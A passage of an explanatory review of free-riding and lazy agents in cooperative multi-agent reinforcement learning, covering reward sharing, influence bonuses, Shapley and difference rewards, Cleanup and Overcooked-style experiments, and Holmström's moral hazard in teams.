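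Weng and Lee also blame the sharing itself, but the evidence for that is weaker. They randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, and looked for the strongest temptation to defect at which cooperation stayed above a minimum level. With one network, that limit kept falling as exploration increased, but with ten it partly recovered. However, the minimum was 55 percent cooperative actions for the single network and only 15 percent for the ten, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration without making it common. With a true team reward, an agent gains nothing by defecting, so the same collapse needn't occur.

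### What sharing prevents

Recent comparisons mostly find that sharing one network suits agents with similar jobs. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no general benefit from sharing across its tasks, but a clear benefit in traffic control, where the agents are alike. Sharing was less effective for a robot hand and for voltage control, where the agents have specialized roles. *CocoRNA* (2026), which divides the design of an RNA molecule among several agents, favours separate policies because the agents face different sub-tasks.

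The case for sharing a network to reduce laziness is strongest when a player is idle because it lacks practice, as in the maze. The shared network gives that player its teammate's skill. Sharing doesn't remove an individual penalty that makes resting the better choice, and it can't stop a player from idling in a particular situation or when given a particular label.

Labels can also carry much more information than a 1 or a 0. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single language model uses the same weights to rewrite a question, select documents and write the answer. It kept doing all three jobs under a shared reward. But a model that can take on such different jobs when told to can also learn to do very little in one of them, and language models that share weights have become lazy.

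## StarCraft and football with rare rewards: paying agents to affect the world

In the 2017 maze, the team scored points for every object it picked up or dropped off. Many tasks give far less feedback. A football team may get a reward only when it wins, after each player has made hundreds of moves. *Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) argued that laziness is one reason teams learn badly from rare rewards, and proposed giving agents a bonus for affecting their surroundings.

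### Why rare rewards make laziness worse

Liu and colleagues report that lazy agents harm both exploration and exploitation (using what the team has already learned). An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose a football team has three untrained attackers, and each scores by chance in one match out of 1,000 if they keep moving. If all three keep moving, the team scores in about one match out of 333. If two stand still, the first goal takes three times as long, and until then training can't distinguish good moves from bad ones. If a goal requires a pass, a team with one active attacker may never score.

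When the active attacker scores, the other two receive the same reward for standing still. If the team scores in one match out of 1,000, the baseline is 0.001. A match with a goal is then 0.999 above the baseline, and a match without one is 0.001 below it. It therefore takes 999 goalless matches to undo how much one goal reinforces standing still. The updates are still correct on average, as they were for robot B in the warehouse, but B's errors cancelled within a few rounds.

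Finding a reward occasionally may not be enough either. In *TMAE*, Sun, Yao and colleagues trained agents for 60,000 steps on a box-pushing task with rare rewards. Agents trained with QMIX, a successor to value decomposition that combines the agents' values more flexibly, never completed the task. They also tested the method from *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which encourages exploration according to each agent's contribution. Agents trained with this method completed the task 233 times during training but succeeded in only 3.2 percent of tests afterwards.

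### Laziness as having no effect

Liu and colleagues call an agent or a team fully lazy if its actions have no causal effect on external states, which are roughly the surroundings that the team acts on, such as the ball or the enemy's soldiers.

A record of past matches isn't enough to establish a causal effect. Suppose the ball ends up near the goal in 80 percent of the moments when player 2 runs forward, and in only 20 percent of the others. Player 2 may be moving the ball, or may run forward whenever a teammate attacks. To find out, we could make player 2 run forward at moments chosen by a coin toss, whatever the teammates are doing. This is an intervention, written do(run). If the ball ends up near the goal half the time whether player 2 runs or not, running has no effect on how often it gets there.

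In symbols, a fully lazy agent is one for which

P(next external states | do(action))

is the same for every action it could take. Researchers can ask a similar question about a team of language models by hiding one agent's text from the next.

Under this definition, an agent can contribute little without being fully lazy. A robot that knocks parcels off the belt, for example, hurts the team but isn't fully lazy. Whether an agent counts as lazy also depends on how far ahead we look. A soldier who is still running towards the battle has no immediate effect on the enemy, but may decide the fight a few seconds later.

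### A bonus for each agent and one for joint effects

Replaying a match from every moment with every alternative action would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues train a model that predicts how external states will change. They use it for counterfactual reasoning, predicting what would have happened in the same situation if an agent had acted differently. If the prediction changes a lot, the agent's action had a large effect. Agents can earn one bonus for individual effects and another for joint effects, both long before the team wins anything.

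The second bonus is needed because measuring each agent's effect separately can miss their joint effect. Suppose two robots push a light crate that either could move alone. If we replace one robot's push with waiting, the other still moves the crate, so each robot seems to have no effect. The crate stays still only when we replace both pushes, which shows that the robots moved it. But if every member received the joint bonus in full, a third robot that stood idle would receive it too, which would bring back free-riding.

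Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior*, had already tried a bonus for joint effects. They rewarded actions whose joint result couldn't be predicted by combining the predicted effects of each agent alone. Two robots would earn the bonus for lifting a heavy crate together, but not for fetching a parcel each. In tasks such as handling objects with two robot arms, agents learned faster with this bonus than with the rare task reward alone. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a single robot a bonus for causal influence over objects.

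Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed every earlier one on various tasks, including StarCraft battles with rare rewards and Google Research Football, a football simulator. Cao, Yang and colleagues later found less favourable results in *Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they compared it with their own method and two older ones on two counterattack scenarios from the same simulator. The table gives the percentage of matches each method won.

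| Method | Hard counterattack | Easy counterattack |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| Value decomposition (plain sum) | 47.2 | 70.1 |
| QMIX | 41.5 | 66.2 |

Liu and colleagues' method scored 2.8 points higher than the plain sum from 2017 in the hard scenario and 2.1 points lower in the easy one. Each method had only five training runs, so gaps this small may be due to chance. The bonus may also matter more where rewards are rarer.

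### A bonus for changing what teammates do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier rewarded agents for influencing other agents' actions. Their method compares a teammate's action probabilities, given what the agent just did, with the average of those probabilities over everything the agent might have done. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

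Suppose an agent moves half the time. Its teammate turns left with probability 0.9 when the agent moves and 0.1 when it stands still, so the average is 0.5. When the agent moves, its bonus is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

When the agent stands still, the same two terms appear with the teammate's actions swapped, and the bonus is again 0.37. Standing still can therefore earn as much as moving if the teammate responds to it.

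Jaques and colleagues used two social dilemma games in which agents, each with its own reward and its own network, collect apples. In one game, an agent trained with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, while the others wandered about waiting for apples to appear. Its movement therefore signalled that an apple was nearby, even to agents that couldn't see the apple. This agent would have looked the laziest by a count of steps, yet in both games the group collected more reward with the bonus than without it.

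Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in unhelpful ways, such as by blocking their path. In a second experiment, they therefore rewarded influence through messages, which the receiver can ignore. The receiver's own training rewards only apples, so it should learn to respond to a message only if the information helps. Agents that were influenced more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

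A lookout who warns teammates would earn the social bonus at once, because the warning changes what they do. A bonus for changing external states may not reward the warning unless the model predicts effects several steps ahead, because the warning has no immediate effect on the enemy.

### Pushing an empty crate

A bonus for changing the world also rewards useless changes. Suppose robot B can fetch a parcel, wait, or push an empty crate back and forth. As before, a fetch succeeds half the time and a delivered parcel is worth 1 point. B also receives a bonus of λ for each object it moves. The table leaves out robot A's deliveries, which are the same whatever B does.

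| Robot B's action | Average team reward | Average number of objects moved | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a parcel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5λ |
| Push the empty crate | 0 | 1 | λ |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fetching is best as long as λ is below 1. If the team instead gets its point only when a whole order is complete, and one fetch raises the chance of that by 0.01, then fetching earns 0.01 + 0.5λ. Pushing the crate is then better whenever λ is above 0.02. So the rarer the reward, the smaller the bonus has to be to keep fetching the better choice, even though rare rewards are the reason for adding a bonus.

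In the first version, the bonus could help against free-riding. If fetching and pushing each reduce B's reward by 0.6 through battery wear, B does best to wait when there is no bonus, but to fetch when λ is between 0.2 and 1. Better credit assignment alone can't make fetching B's best choice.

A robot that pushes a crate all day isn't lazy by Liu and colleagues' definition, and researchers who look only at scores may not notice this behaviour. *Minding Motivation* (2025) found only a handful of papers that check how added bonuses change what agents do. Many experiments also use tasks that agents can't learn without the bonus, so there is no normal behaviour to compare with.

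The opposite mistake is to treat an agent as lazy when staying still is useful. For most of a match, nothing a goalkeeper does affects the ball. A bonus for moving the ball gives the goalkeeper a reason to leave the goal, even though the team needs someone there when a shot comes. Rewards based on a language model's judgments can have a similar problem. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), an agent in a simulated rescue received rewards learned from a language model's rankings. These rewards penalized the agent when its teammate made significant progress and it did "nothing special". The paper presents this penalty as a way to avoid lazy agents, but it could also punish an agent that has nothing useful to do.

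In other cases, a bonus for effect can reward work that a simple count would miss. The StarCraft soldier who lured most of the 24 enemies away from its teammates greatly changed the enemies' positions, whether or not it killed any of them.

### Which effects deserve a bonus

A designer could leave the empty crate out of the external states, but would need to know beforehand that crates don't matter. Sun and colleagues criticize Liu and colleagues' method for relying on such knowledge. Their own method estimates from past play how much each part of the state affects the reward, then encourages agents to explore the parts that matter most.

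In a StarCraft battle of five soldiers against six, the team gained 10 points for each enemy it killed and lost 5 for each soldier it lost. The method assigned weights of 0.66 to 0.80 to the enemies' health, but only 0.07 to 0.14 to their vertical positions. An empty crate should get a weight near zero. Sun and colleagues compared the method with other exploration methods, but not with Liu and colleagues' method. It did better than the others in six of eight football and StarCraft scenarios and about as well in the other two. Its bonus depends on which state the team reaches, not on who got it there, so an idle member can still benefit from its teammates' exploration.

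Other researchers refined the bonus for influencing teammates. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for affecting its teammates' next states, such as their positions, rather than their actions. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025) reward influence that makes the team more likely to encounter new situations.

In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address harmful influence. In their example, several predators chase prey. One predator can help another by giving way, or harm it by forcing it off a good route. Both actions strongly affect the teammate, so Yu and colleagues multiply the bonus by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage, which here measures whether things went better than expected after the latest moves. They also use a learned model to predict effects several steps ahead,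 so giving way can earn a bonus even if it helps only later.

On three StarCraft maps, a standard method won an average of 75.6 percent of battles without any bonus, 84.4 percent with the bonus but not the multiplier, and 88.8 percent with both. Since the bonus helped even without the multiplier to make it selective, harmful influence was apparently not a large obstacle in these battles. Looking three steps ahead worked best. With ten steps, the model's errors grew so large that the win rate fell to 68.2 percent, lower than with no bonus.

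The multiplier is the same for the whole team. If robot B gets in robot C's way just as robot A delivers a parcel, B may still receive a bonus for its effect on C. Yu and colleagues state that the multiplier isn't meant to assign individual credit.

*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) links individual credit more directly to the team reward by penalizing agents whose observations show no causal connection to it. The paper reports that both the team and its individual members improved. Under this method, a robot that only pushes an empty crate should get no credit.

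Cao and colleagues also estimate how much each agent's actions affect the team reward, but use the estimate to encourage the agents with the most effect to explore. In football, they want the player who contributes most to take the shot. Their method could make the trap from the 2017 footnote worse, since a weaker player with little effect gets less encouragement to practise. In the one StarCraft battle for which they show the weights, the agents' weights differed by only about 10 percent, so any harm there was probably small.

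## Three small tasks under five ways of paying the team

Bonuses for affecting the world add to the team's score. A designer can instead keep the score as it is and change how much of it each agent receives. Whether that gets an idle agent to work depends on how the agents' efforts combine, as an example with two agents shows.

### The tasks and the payments

In every round, agents A and B each either work or idle, and work always succeeds. In the additive task, the team reward is the number of agents that work, as when two robots fetch parcels from separate shelves. In the either-suffices task, the reward is 1 if at least one agent works, as when either of two robots can open a door. In the both-needed task, the reward is 1 only if both work, as with the heavy crate.

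The designer can give each agent the whole team reward or an equal split, which is half of it. In the additive task, the designer can also reward each agent for its own measured output. The other tasks have no separate output for each agent, because the agents' work interacts.

Two other ways of paying the team are based on estimates of each agent's contribution. The difference reward is the team's score minus what the team would have scored without the agent. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is an agent's contribution averaged over all orders in which the team could have been assembled. Here an idle agent counts as absent, so it receives 0.

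If A and B both work, they can join in two possible orders. When either agent suffices, the first to join raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each receives 1/2. When both are needed, the second to join raises the score from 0 to 1, and each again receives 1/2. An agent that works alone receives the whole score, which is 1 if either agent suffices and 0 if both are needed.

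Suppose A works with probability p. B's gain from working is its average payment when it works minus its average payment when it idles. When either agent's work suffices, B receives 1 for working and an average of p for idling under the whole team reward, so its gain is 1 − p. Under the Shapley value, B receives 1/2 if both work, 1 if only B works, and 0 if B idles, so its gain is p/2 + (1 − p), or 1 − p/2. The table gives B's gain in every case.

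| Payment to each agent | Additive | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team reward | 1 | 1 − p | p |
| Equal split | 1/2 | (1 − p)/2 | p/2 |
| Own measured output | 1 | not defined | not defined |
| Difference reward | 1 | 1 − p | p |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 − p/2 | p/2 |

None of the gains is negative, so B never does better by idling as long as effort carries no penalty. But the gains differ in size, and some are much harder to detect than others.

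### A partner who almost always works

Suppose either agent can complete the task alone, and A works in 95 percent of rounds. By working, B gains on average 0.05 under the whole team reward or the difference reward, 0.025 under an equal split, and 0.525 under the Shapley value.

In the dilution calculation, a gain counted as detectable if it was at least twice the typical random error. By that rule, B needs 76 rounds of each action to detect its gain under the whole team reward, but only one round of each under the Shapley value. An equal split also takes 76 rounds of each, because it halves both the gain and the noise.

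However, the team's score rises by only 0.05 on average when B works. The Shapley value rewards B mostly for a result that A would nearly always have delivered alone. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on B's own action leaves B's average gain unchanged. The difference reward subtracts what the team would have scored without B, which B can't affect. The Shapley value has no such guarantee if it treats absent agents as removed, so training on it may lead away from the best team score.

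Ben-Gal and Tong also describe contributions calculated by replacing an absent agent with its usual behaviour instead of removing it. A Shapley value based on these contributions keeps the team's objective, but B's gain is again 0.05. The stronger incentive to work therefore comes entirely from rewarding B for more than its effect on the score.

The difference reward gives the same average gains as the whole team reward, so it can help only by reducing noise. In the additive task it removes all the noise, because B receives exactly 1 for working and 0 for idling, whatever A does. When either agent's work is enough, it only shifts the noise from idling to working. Under the whole team reward, B receives a fixed amount for working and a random amount for idling, and the difference reward reverses this with the same variance. When both agents must work, the team scores nothing without B, so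 the difference reward equals the team reward and the noise is unchanged.

Comparing B with its own usual behaviour does better in those two tasks. If B works half the time, subtracting the average of the scores its two actions would produce halves the variance.

When the task needs both agents and A never works, B's gain from working is 0 under every payment in the table. The same is true for A if B never works. None of these payments gets two idle agents to start working, because an agent working alone contributes nothing. Exploration helps only slowly. If each agent tries working at random in 1 percent of rounds, they work together about once in 10,000 rounds. A reward for an intermediate step, such as taking hold of the crate, would give each agent something to learn from on its own.

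### When work costs the worker something

In a variant of the either-suffices task, working lowers that agent's own payoff by 0.4. The team's point, minus the effort of everyone who works, is worth 0.6 with one worker and 0.2 with two, so one agent should rest.

Under the whole team reward, B's gain from working is 1 − p − 0.4, which is positive only if A works less than 60 percent of the time. If A always works, B rests, and this is efficient. Under the Shapley value, B's gain from working is 1 − p/2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.1 whatever A does. The same holds for A, so both work and the net result falls to 0.2. Subtracting effort from the team's score before calculating the Shapley value doesn't help, because when A works, B still receives 0.1 for working and 0 for resting.

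A payment that wakes a redundant agent can therefore also keep an agent busy for nothing. Teams of language models face this problem too, because every extra worker uses more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *s³* (2026) uses a team reward of the either-suffices kind, in which the team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the correct answer. It charges the cost of tokens to the whole team. A success earns

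1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used).

With two agents, the reward for success is 0.875 if one uses its full token allowance and the other stays silent, and 0.75 if both use their full allowances. If one agent is sure to succeed, staying silent is best for the other agent and for the team. A failure earns 0 however few tokens the team has used, so a failing team gains nothing by giving up early.

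An equal split can cause the opposite problem when each agent pays for its own effort. In the additive task, a worker adds 1 to the team's score but receives only 0.5, so at a private cost of 0.6 it free-rides, like robot B in the warehouse. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, gives a formula for the effort at which each of n agents settles when they split the output equally:

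effort = (ωβ/(n·c))^(1/(1 − β)).

Here c is the cost of a unit of effort, ω scales the output, and β, which is between 0 and 1, sets how fast the return on extra effort falls. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the team cuts each member's effort to a quarter.

### Collecting objects and playing football

Balch's experiments, described earlier, fit the table fairly well. Individual rewards worked better for collecting objects, where the team's score is close to a sum of separate deliveries, and the shared reward worked better in football, where players depend on one another.

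In the collecting task, Balch also tried a shaped reward, which gave robots credit for the intermediate steps of picking up an object and carrying it towards a bin, as well as for delivering it. Robots with this reward learned fastest, but with enough practice those rewarded only for their own deliveries did about equally well. Balch generally preferred to reward deliveries alone, because such rewards depend less on the designer's ideas about how to do the task. In Balch's tests on real robots, alone and in pairs, the robots performed much better with policies learned from individual delivery rewards than with their initial random policies.

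The footballers' policies settled sooner under individual rewards. After 100 games, policy changes averaged 0.05 per game, compared with 0.25 under the shared reward. The individual reward was apparently easier to learn from, but the resulting policies were worse for the team.

Even collecting objects isn't fully additive. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of two agents that gather resources and lose a little reward at every step. If they share one reward, the best plan is to divide the resources so that the team finishes quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it collects, an agent may do better by first taking the resources near its partner, even though the job then takes longer.

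Robots can also get in each other's way. Suppose a robot delivers three objects, but its teammates deliver two fewer because they steer around it. Its own output is 3, but its difference reward is 1. In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (2024), Kaminka and Douchan model a robot swarm's score as the sum of the items its members collect, but each robot's reward includes an estimate of the effect of its absence. They report that this worked with real and simulated robots, and that it was important for robots to behave differently from one another.

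### No reward for helping

The standard objection to individual rewards, which Panait and Luke raised in 2005, is that agents have no reason to help each other. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) compared individual rewards with a team reward and with mixtures of the two.

Mao and colleagues trained routers, the devices that direct internet traffic, to split traffic among several paths so that the busiest link in the network carried as little load as possible. The global reward depended on that link. A narrow local reward depended only on the links next to the router, and a wider one on every link over which the router could send traffic. The researchers also added the global and local rewards together, and in a further version gradually reduced the weight of the local reward during training. The table gives the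 number of training runs out of ten that converged, with the narrow local reward before the slash and the wide one after it.

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Local | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| Global plus local | 6 / 8 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 3 |
| Global plus fading local | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 6 / 5 |

When training with the narrow local reward failed on the simple network, the most or least loaded link was usually one that the reward left out, so the routers were not rewarded for adjusting its load. In every case, training converged more often with the combined rewards than with the global reward. Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and with ten runs per setting, a difference of one or two runs may be due to chance.

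A fading local reward could also credit an unskilled agent for its own progress early in training, when a team reward may discourage practice, and then give way to the team reward. That might have helped the lazy player in the 2017 maze, but these experiments didn't measure how much each router contributed.

Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, also keep both rewards and train agents to maximize them at the same time. In a task where a team escorts and defends someone, this gave better and more stable results than a direct adaptation of a standard method.

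The difference reward resolves the objection without adding a second goal. If robot B clears an aisle so that A can deliver one more parcel, B's own output is 0, but its difference reward is 1. But the designer has to estimate what A would have delivered without B, which is much harder than counting parcels.

### Six agents, a river and an orchard

Researchers have tested partly shared rewards most directly in Cleanup, a game with a river and an orchard. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow only if agents clean it. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, so an agent that cleans gives up time it could spend earning points for itself.

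In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in this game, with eight training runs for each way of grouping them. Agents with purely individual rewards did badly because too few of them cleaned. In the run the paper shows, five agents relied on a single cleaner.

Radke and colleagues found that six agents earned more as three teams of two or two teams of three, with each team splitting its own rewards equally, than as one team of six. Earlier work had found that agents did best when all of them shared their rewards. The team of six usually had four cleaners and two pickers. In the smaller teams, two of the six agents usually cleaned and four picked, which gave the highest scores.

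Some free-riding remained even in the best arrangement, three teams of two. One team did no cleaning and relied on the other two to do it. Two cleaners were enough for six agents, so this didn't obviously reduce the total, but the team that didn't clean got more than its share.

In another game, Radke and colleagues had 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma in randomly chosen pairs. Cooperating cost an agent c and gave its partner b. If the two were teammates and split the proceeds, each gained (b − c)/2 when one of them cooperated. If they weren't teammates, the cooperator lost c. An agent that doesn't know its partner's team therefore gains by cooperating only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c).

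For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, that threshold is one third. With five teams, the actual chance was one fifth, yet agents learned to cooperate with everyone, even though they could see each partner's team and could have defected against outsiders. When the benefit was only 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected against outsiders. The incentive calculation therefore didn't fully predict what the agents learned.

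### Mixing one's own reward with everyone's

A follow-up, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), made each agent's reward a weighted mixture of its own points, its team's average and the average of all six agents. The agents again played Cleanup, in three teams of two. The table shows what an agent receives for one apple, depending on who picks it, and the average reward per agent in an episode. The rewards for each apple add up to 1 across the six agents, so the averages are comparable.

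| Weights | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Another team's apple | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the six-agent average | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 own, 0.8 six-agent average | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 own, 0.8 team | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 own, 0.6 team | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

A small weight on each agent's own points raised the team's score by 33 percent over full sharing. Under full sharing, the typical run again had four cleaners and two pickers, and each cleaner received a sixth of a point for every apple, whoever picked it. A surplus cleaner could have raised the team's score and its own reward by switching to picking, but it would have had to detect that rise among the results of five other agents. With a weight of 0.2 on its own points, an agent earned two and a half times as much for an apple it picked itself as for one picked by another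 agent. The typical run then had two cleaners and four pickers.

Too much weight on an agent's own points brought free-riding back. With a weight of 0.4, only one of the three teams clearly divided its work between a cleaner and a picker. An agent on another team began to clean but also went after apples, relying partly on the first team's cleaner. These descriptions come from one typical run per setting, though the averages cover eight runs.

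The surplus cleaners were working, but too many of them were doing the same job. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports a related pattern in groups whose members all share rewards to the same degree. Some agents give up their individual task and do only the work that benefits everyone. The paper calls this a peculiar variant of the lazy agent problem, although these agents may be doing most of that shared work. Giving the agents different degrees of concern for others' rewards produced policies that generalized better.

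### Why a few teammates help and many don't

If full sharing among six agents is worse than sharing between two, the size of the sharing group must matter as well as the mixture. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, using single teams of different sizes that always split their rewards equally.

In the simplest game, an agent must visit one place to set a switch before anyone can collect a reward at another. Two further places are useless. An agent working alone earned only 25.2 percent of the best possible reward, because it failed to learn that setting the switch was worthwhile. A team of two earned 66.5 percent, which was close to the most it could achieve because about a third of what happened was random. Larger teams brought diminishing returns, with too many visits to the switch and too few to the reward.

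Radke and colleagues attribute the benefit of a teammate to the timing of rewards. A lone agent receives nothing when it sets the switch. If a teammate is collecting at that moment, the agent receives half of the teammate's reward, which reinforces that action. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent in a useless place would receive the same half. But teammates can collect again only after someone has set the switch, so an agent should receive more shared rewards after visiting the switch than after visiting a useless place.

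Radke and colleagues prove that as a team grows, an equal split approaches the average individual reward, whatever any one agent does. In the limit, the reward carries no information about an agent's own actions. A designer could offset the shrinking of the reward by multiplying it by the number of agents, but this wouldn't undo the dilution, because it would enlarge the noise from the other agents just as much.

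In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most per agent, with half the members cleaning and half picking apples. In the team of four, one cleaner took the upper half of the river and the other the lower half. A team of six had three cleaners, but two of them mostly cleaned the same stretch, which produced few extra apples. Teams of two to four also did best in a larger game where agents had to gather both food and water.

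### Rewarding language models for being right

Designers of language-model teams face the same choice, except that each agent can produce a complete answer. They could reward every agent with the average of the individual results. *s³* argues that this encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then debate until they agree. It instead rewards the team's best outcome, so an extra agent increases the reward only if it contributes something.

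*COSAC* (2026) trained agents on multiple-choice questions under several team rewards. One was additive: the share of agents that answered correctly. Another, the consensus reward, was 0 unless the most common answer was correct, in which case it was the share of agents that gave that answer. Suppose one of three agents is right and the other two agree on a wrong answer. The additive reward is 1/3, but the consensus reward is 0. Under the consensus reward, the correct agent gets nothing until a teammate also answers correctly, which resembles the both-needed task.

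The paper's own method estimates each agent's contribution from what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. It did better than the alternatives under both rewards and under an even mixture of them, and its lead was largest under the consensus reward. The comparison used only ten questions, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

But individual credit isn't always necessary. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that agents with shared weights, trained only on the team reward, matched credit-assignment methods on the same StarCraft tests.

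## A kitchen where every step costs: free-riding as an equilibrium

In most of the tasks so far, agents had no penalty for working. When work has a downside that only the agent doing the work bears, such as robot B's battery wear, resting can be the best choice even for a perfectly trained agent. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), by Qu, Zhang and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology, studies this problem in a simulated kitchen.

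### One cook walks and the other stands still

The kitchen is a five-by-five grid loosely based on the video game Overcooked. Onions appear in two places, and a pot stands in the middle. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, and it can carry one onion at a time. The team earns 1 point when an agent picks up an onion and 10 more when the onion goes into the pot, and both agents receive these points in full. Each move subtracts 0.2 points from the reward of the agent that makes it, and a collision subtracts 2. Both agents can see the whole kitchen, so a limited view can't explain any laziness here, though it might have in the 2017 maze.

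Qu and colleagues ran the training 30 times with a standard method, in which each agent learns independently from the team's points minus its own costs. Every run ended with one agent doing the work while the other avoided moving. The idle agent received the same points as its partner and escaped most of the costs.

Qu and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. That is a little surprising, because an agent that moved in all 128 steps of an episode would lose 25.6 points, while three extra onions in the pot would earn it 33. Resting can therefore be the idle agent's best choice only if its partner leaves very few onions or the two keep colliding. Collisions may well be part of the reason, since each carries the same penalty as ten moves and an unpractised cook probably causes many.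 If so, the idle agent resembles the clumsy player in the maze, which learned to stay out of its teammate's way.

### When two idlers meet

This problem does not show up in the training score, because every pair that trained together includes a worker. It shows up in cross-play, which tests an agent with partners it did not train with.

Suppose we train many pairs of agents, and the first agent becomes the worker in half of them and the second agent in the other half. If we then combine the first agent of one pair with the second agent of another, half of the new pairs have one worker, a quarter have two, and a quarter have none. Nothing reaches the pot in the pairs with no worker. Qu and colleagues displayed the scores of all pairings as a grid of coloured squares. The low scores, where two free-riders met, alternated with high scores in a checkerboard pattern.

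A checkerboard can also appear without free-riding. If one warehouse robot always unloads and the other always stacks, two unloaders paired together will get nothing done, though neither is lazy. The pattern shows that each agent relies on a partner with a different job. To find out whether one agent is resting, a tester also has to look at how much effort each makes.

Qu and colleagues measure free-riding as the difference between the two agents' average private costs, which in the kitchen depend mostly on how many steps each agent takes. An agent that wanders empty-handed incurs the same cost as one that carries onions, so the measure can miss an agent that keeps moving but doesn't help. It also counts an idle agent as free-riding when the team needs only one worker.

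### Why one worker can be better than two

Qu and colleagues show the last point with a smaller game. It is the either-suffices task from the previous section, with a private cost of 0.4 for working. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B works | B rests |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| A rests | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

For agents that maximize their average payoff, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent works and the other idles. The worker gets 0.6 and would get 0 if it stopped, while the idler gets 1 and would get 0.6 if it started working.

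In the remaining equilibrium, both agents choose at random. Each works with probability 0.6, which gives its partner the same expected reward for working as for resting.

With one worker, the two agents' payoffs add up to 1.6. With two workers they add up to 1.2, because the second worker's effort adds no reward. Random choice also averages 1.2, partly because both agents rest in 16 percent of rounds and get nothing. These sums count the team's point twice, once for each agent that receives it, but counting it once leaves the same gap of 0.4 between one worker and two.

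A free-riding pair therefore loses no reward here, as long as it stays together. If we mix the pairs as in the kitchen, a quarter of the new pairs get 0, a quarter get 1.2 and half get 1.6, which averages 1.1. Agents that always work would get 1.2 in every pairing, which is less than a trained pair with one free-rider gets but slightly more than the average for the mixed pairs. A designer who will always run the same two agents together has no reason to make the free-rider work in this game, but does have one if an agent may break down or someone may replace it with a newer model.

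### Why a firm can't pay everyone the full output

In economics, a public goods game is one with a shared benefit and private costs. Language models have played these games too. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981, published in a journal in 1982) analysed the same problem for firms.

Suppose two workers can each work an extra hour, which produces goods worth 10 and takes effort the worker values at 8. Both hours are worth working, but if the two split the output equally, each worker gets only 5 for their own extra hour and skips it. To give both a reason to work, each one's pay must fall by at least 8 when output falls from 20 to 10. The employer sees only the output and can't tell who skipped the hour, so both workers must lose that much. Total pay would then have to fall by at least 16, but the output to be shared falls by only 10.

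*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's article, gives the general proof. At the best level of effort, one more unit of effort costs a worker exactly what it adds to the output. A worker will choose that level only if its pay rises by the full amount it adds. But if everyone's pay must sum to the output, the pay increases must sum to the increase in output, so they can't each equal it. The proof covers every way of dividing the output, including rules with sudden jumps in pay.

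Border also shows that letting some of the output leave the team can solve the problem. In the example, the employer could pay each worker 9 if output reaches 20 and nothing otherwise. A worker who stays at home then saves 8 but loses 9. Someone outside the team has to keep the goods when output falls short, or the workers will be tempted to share them. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

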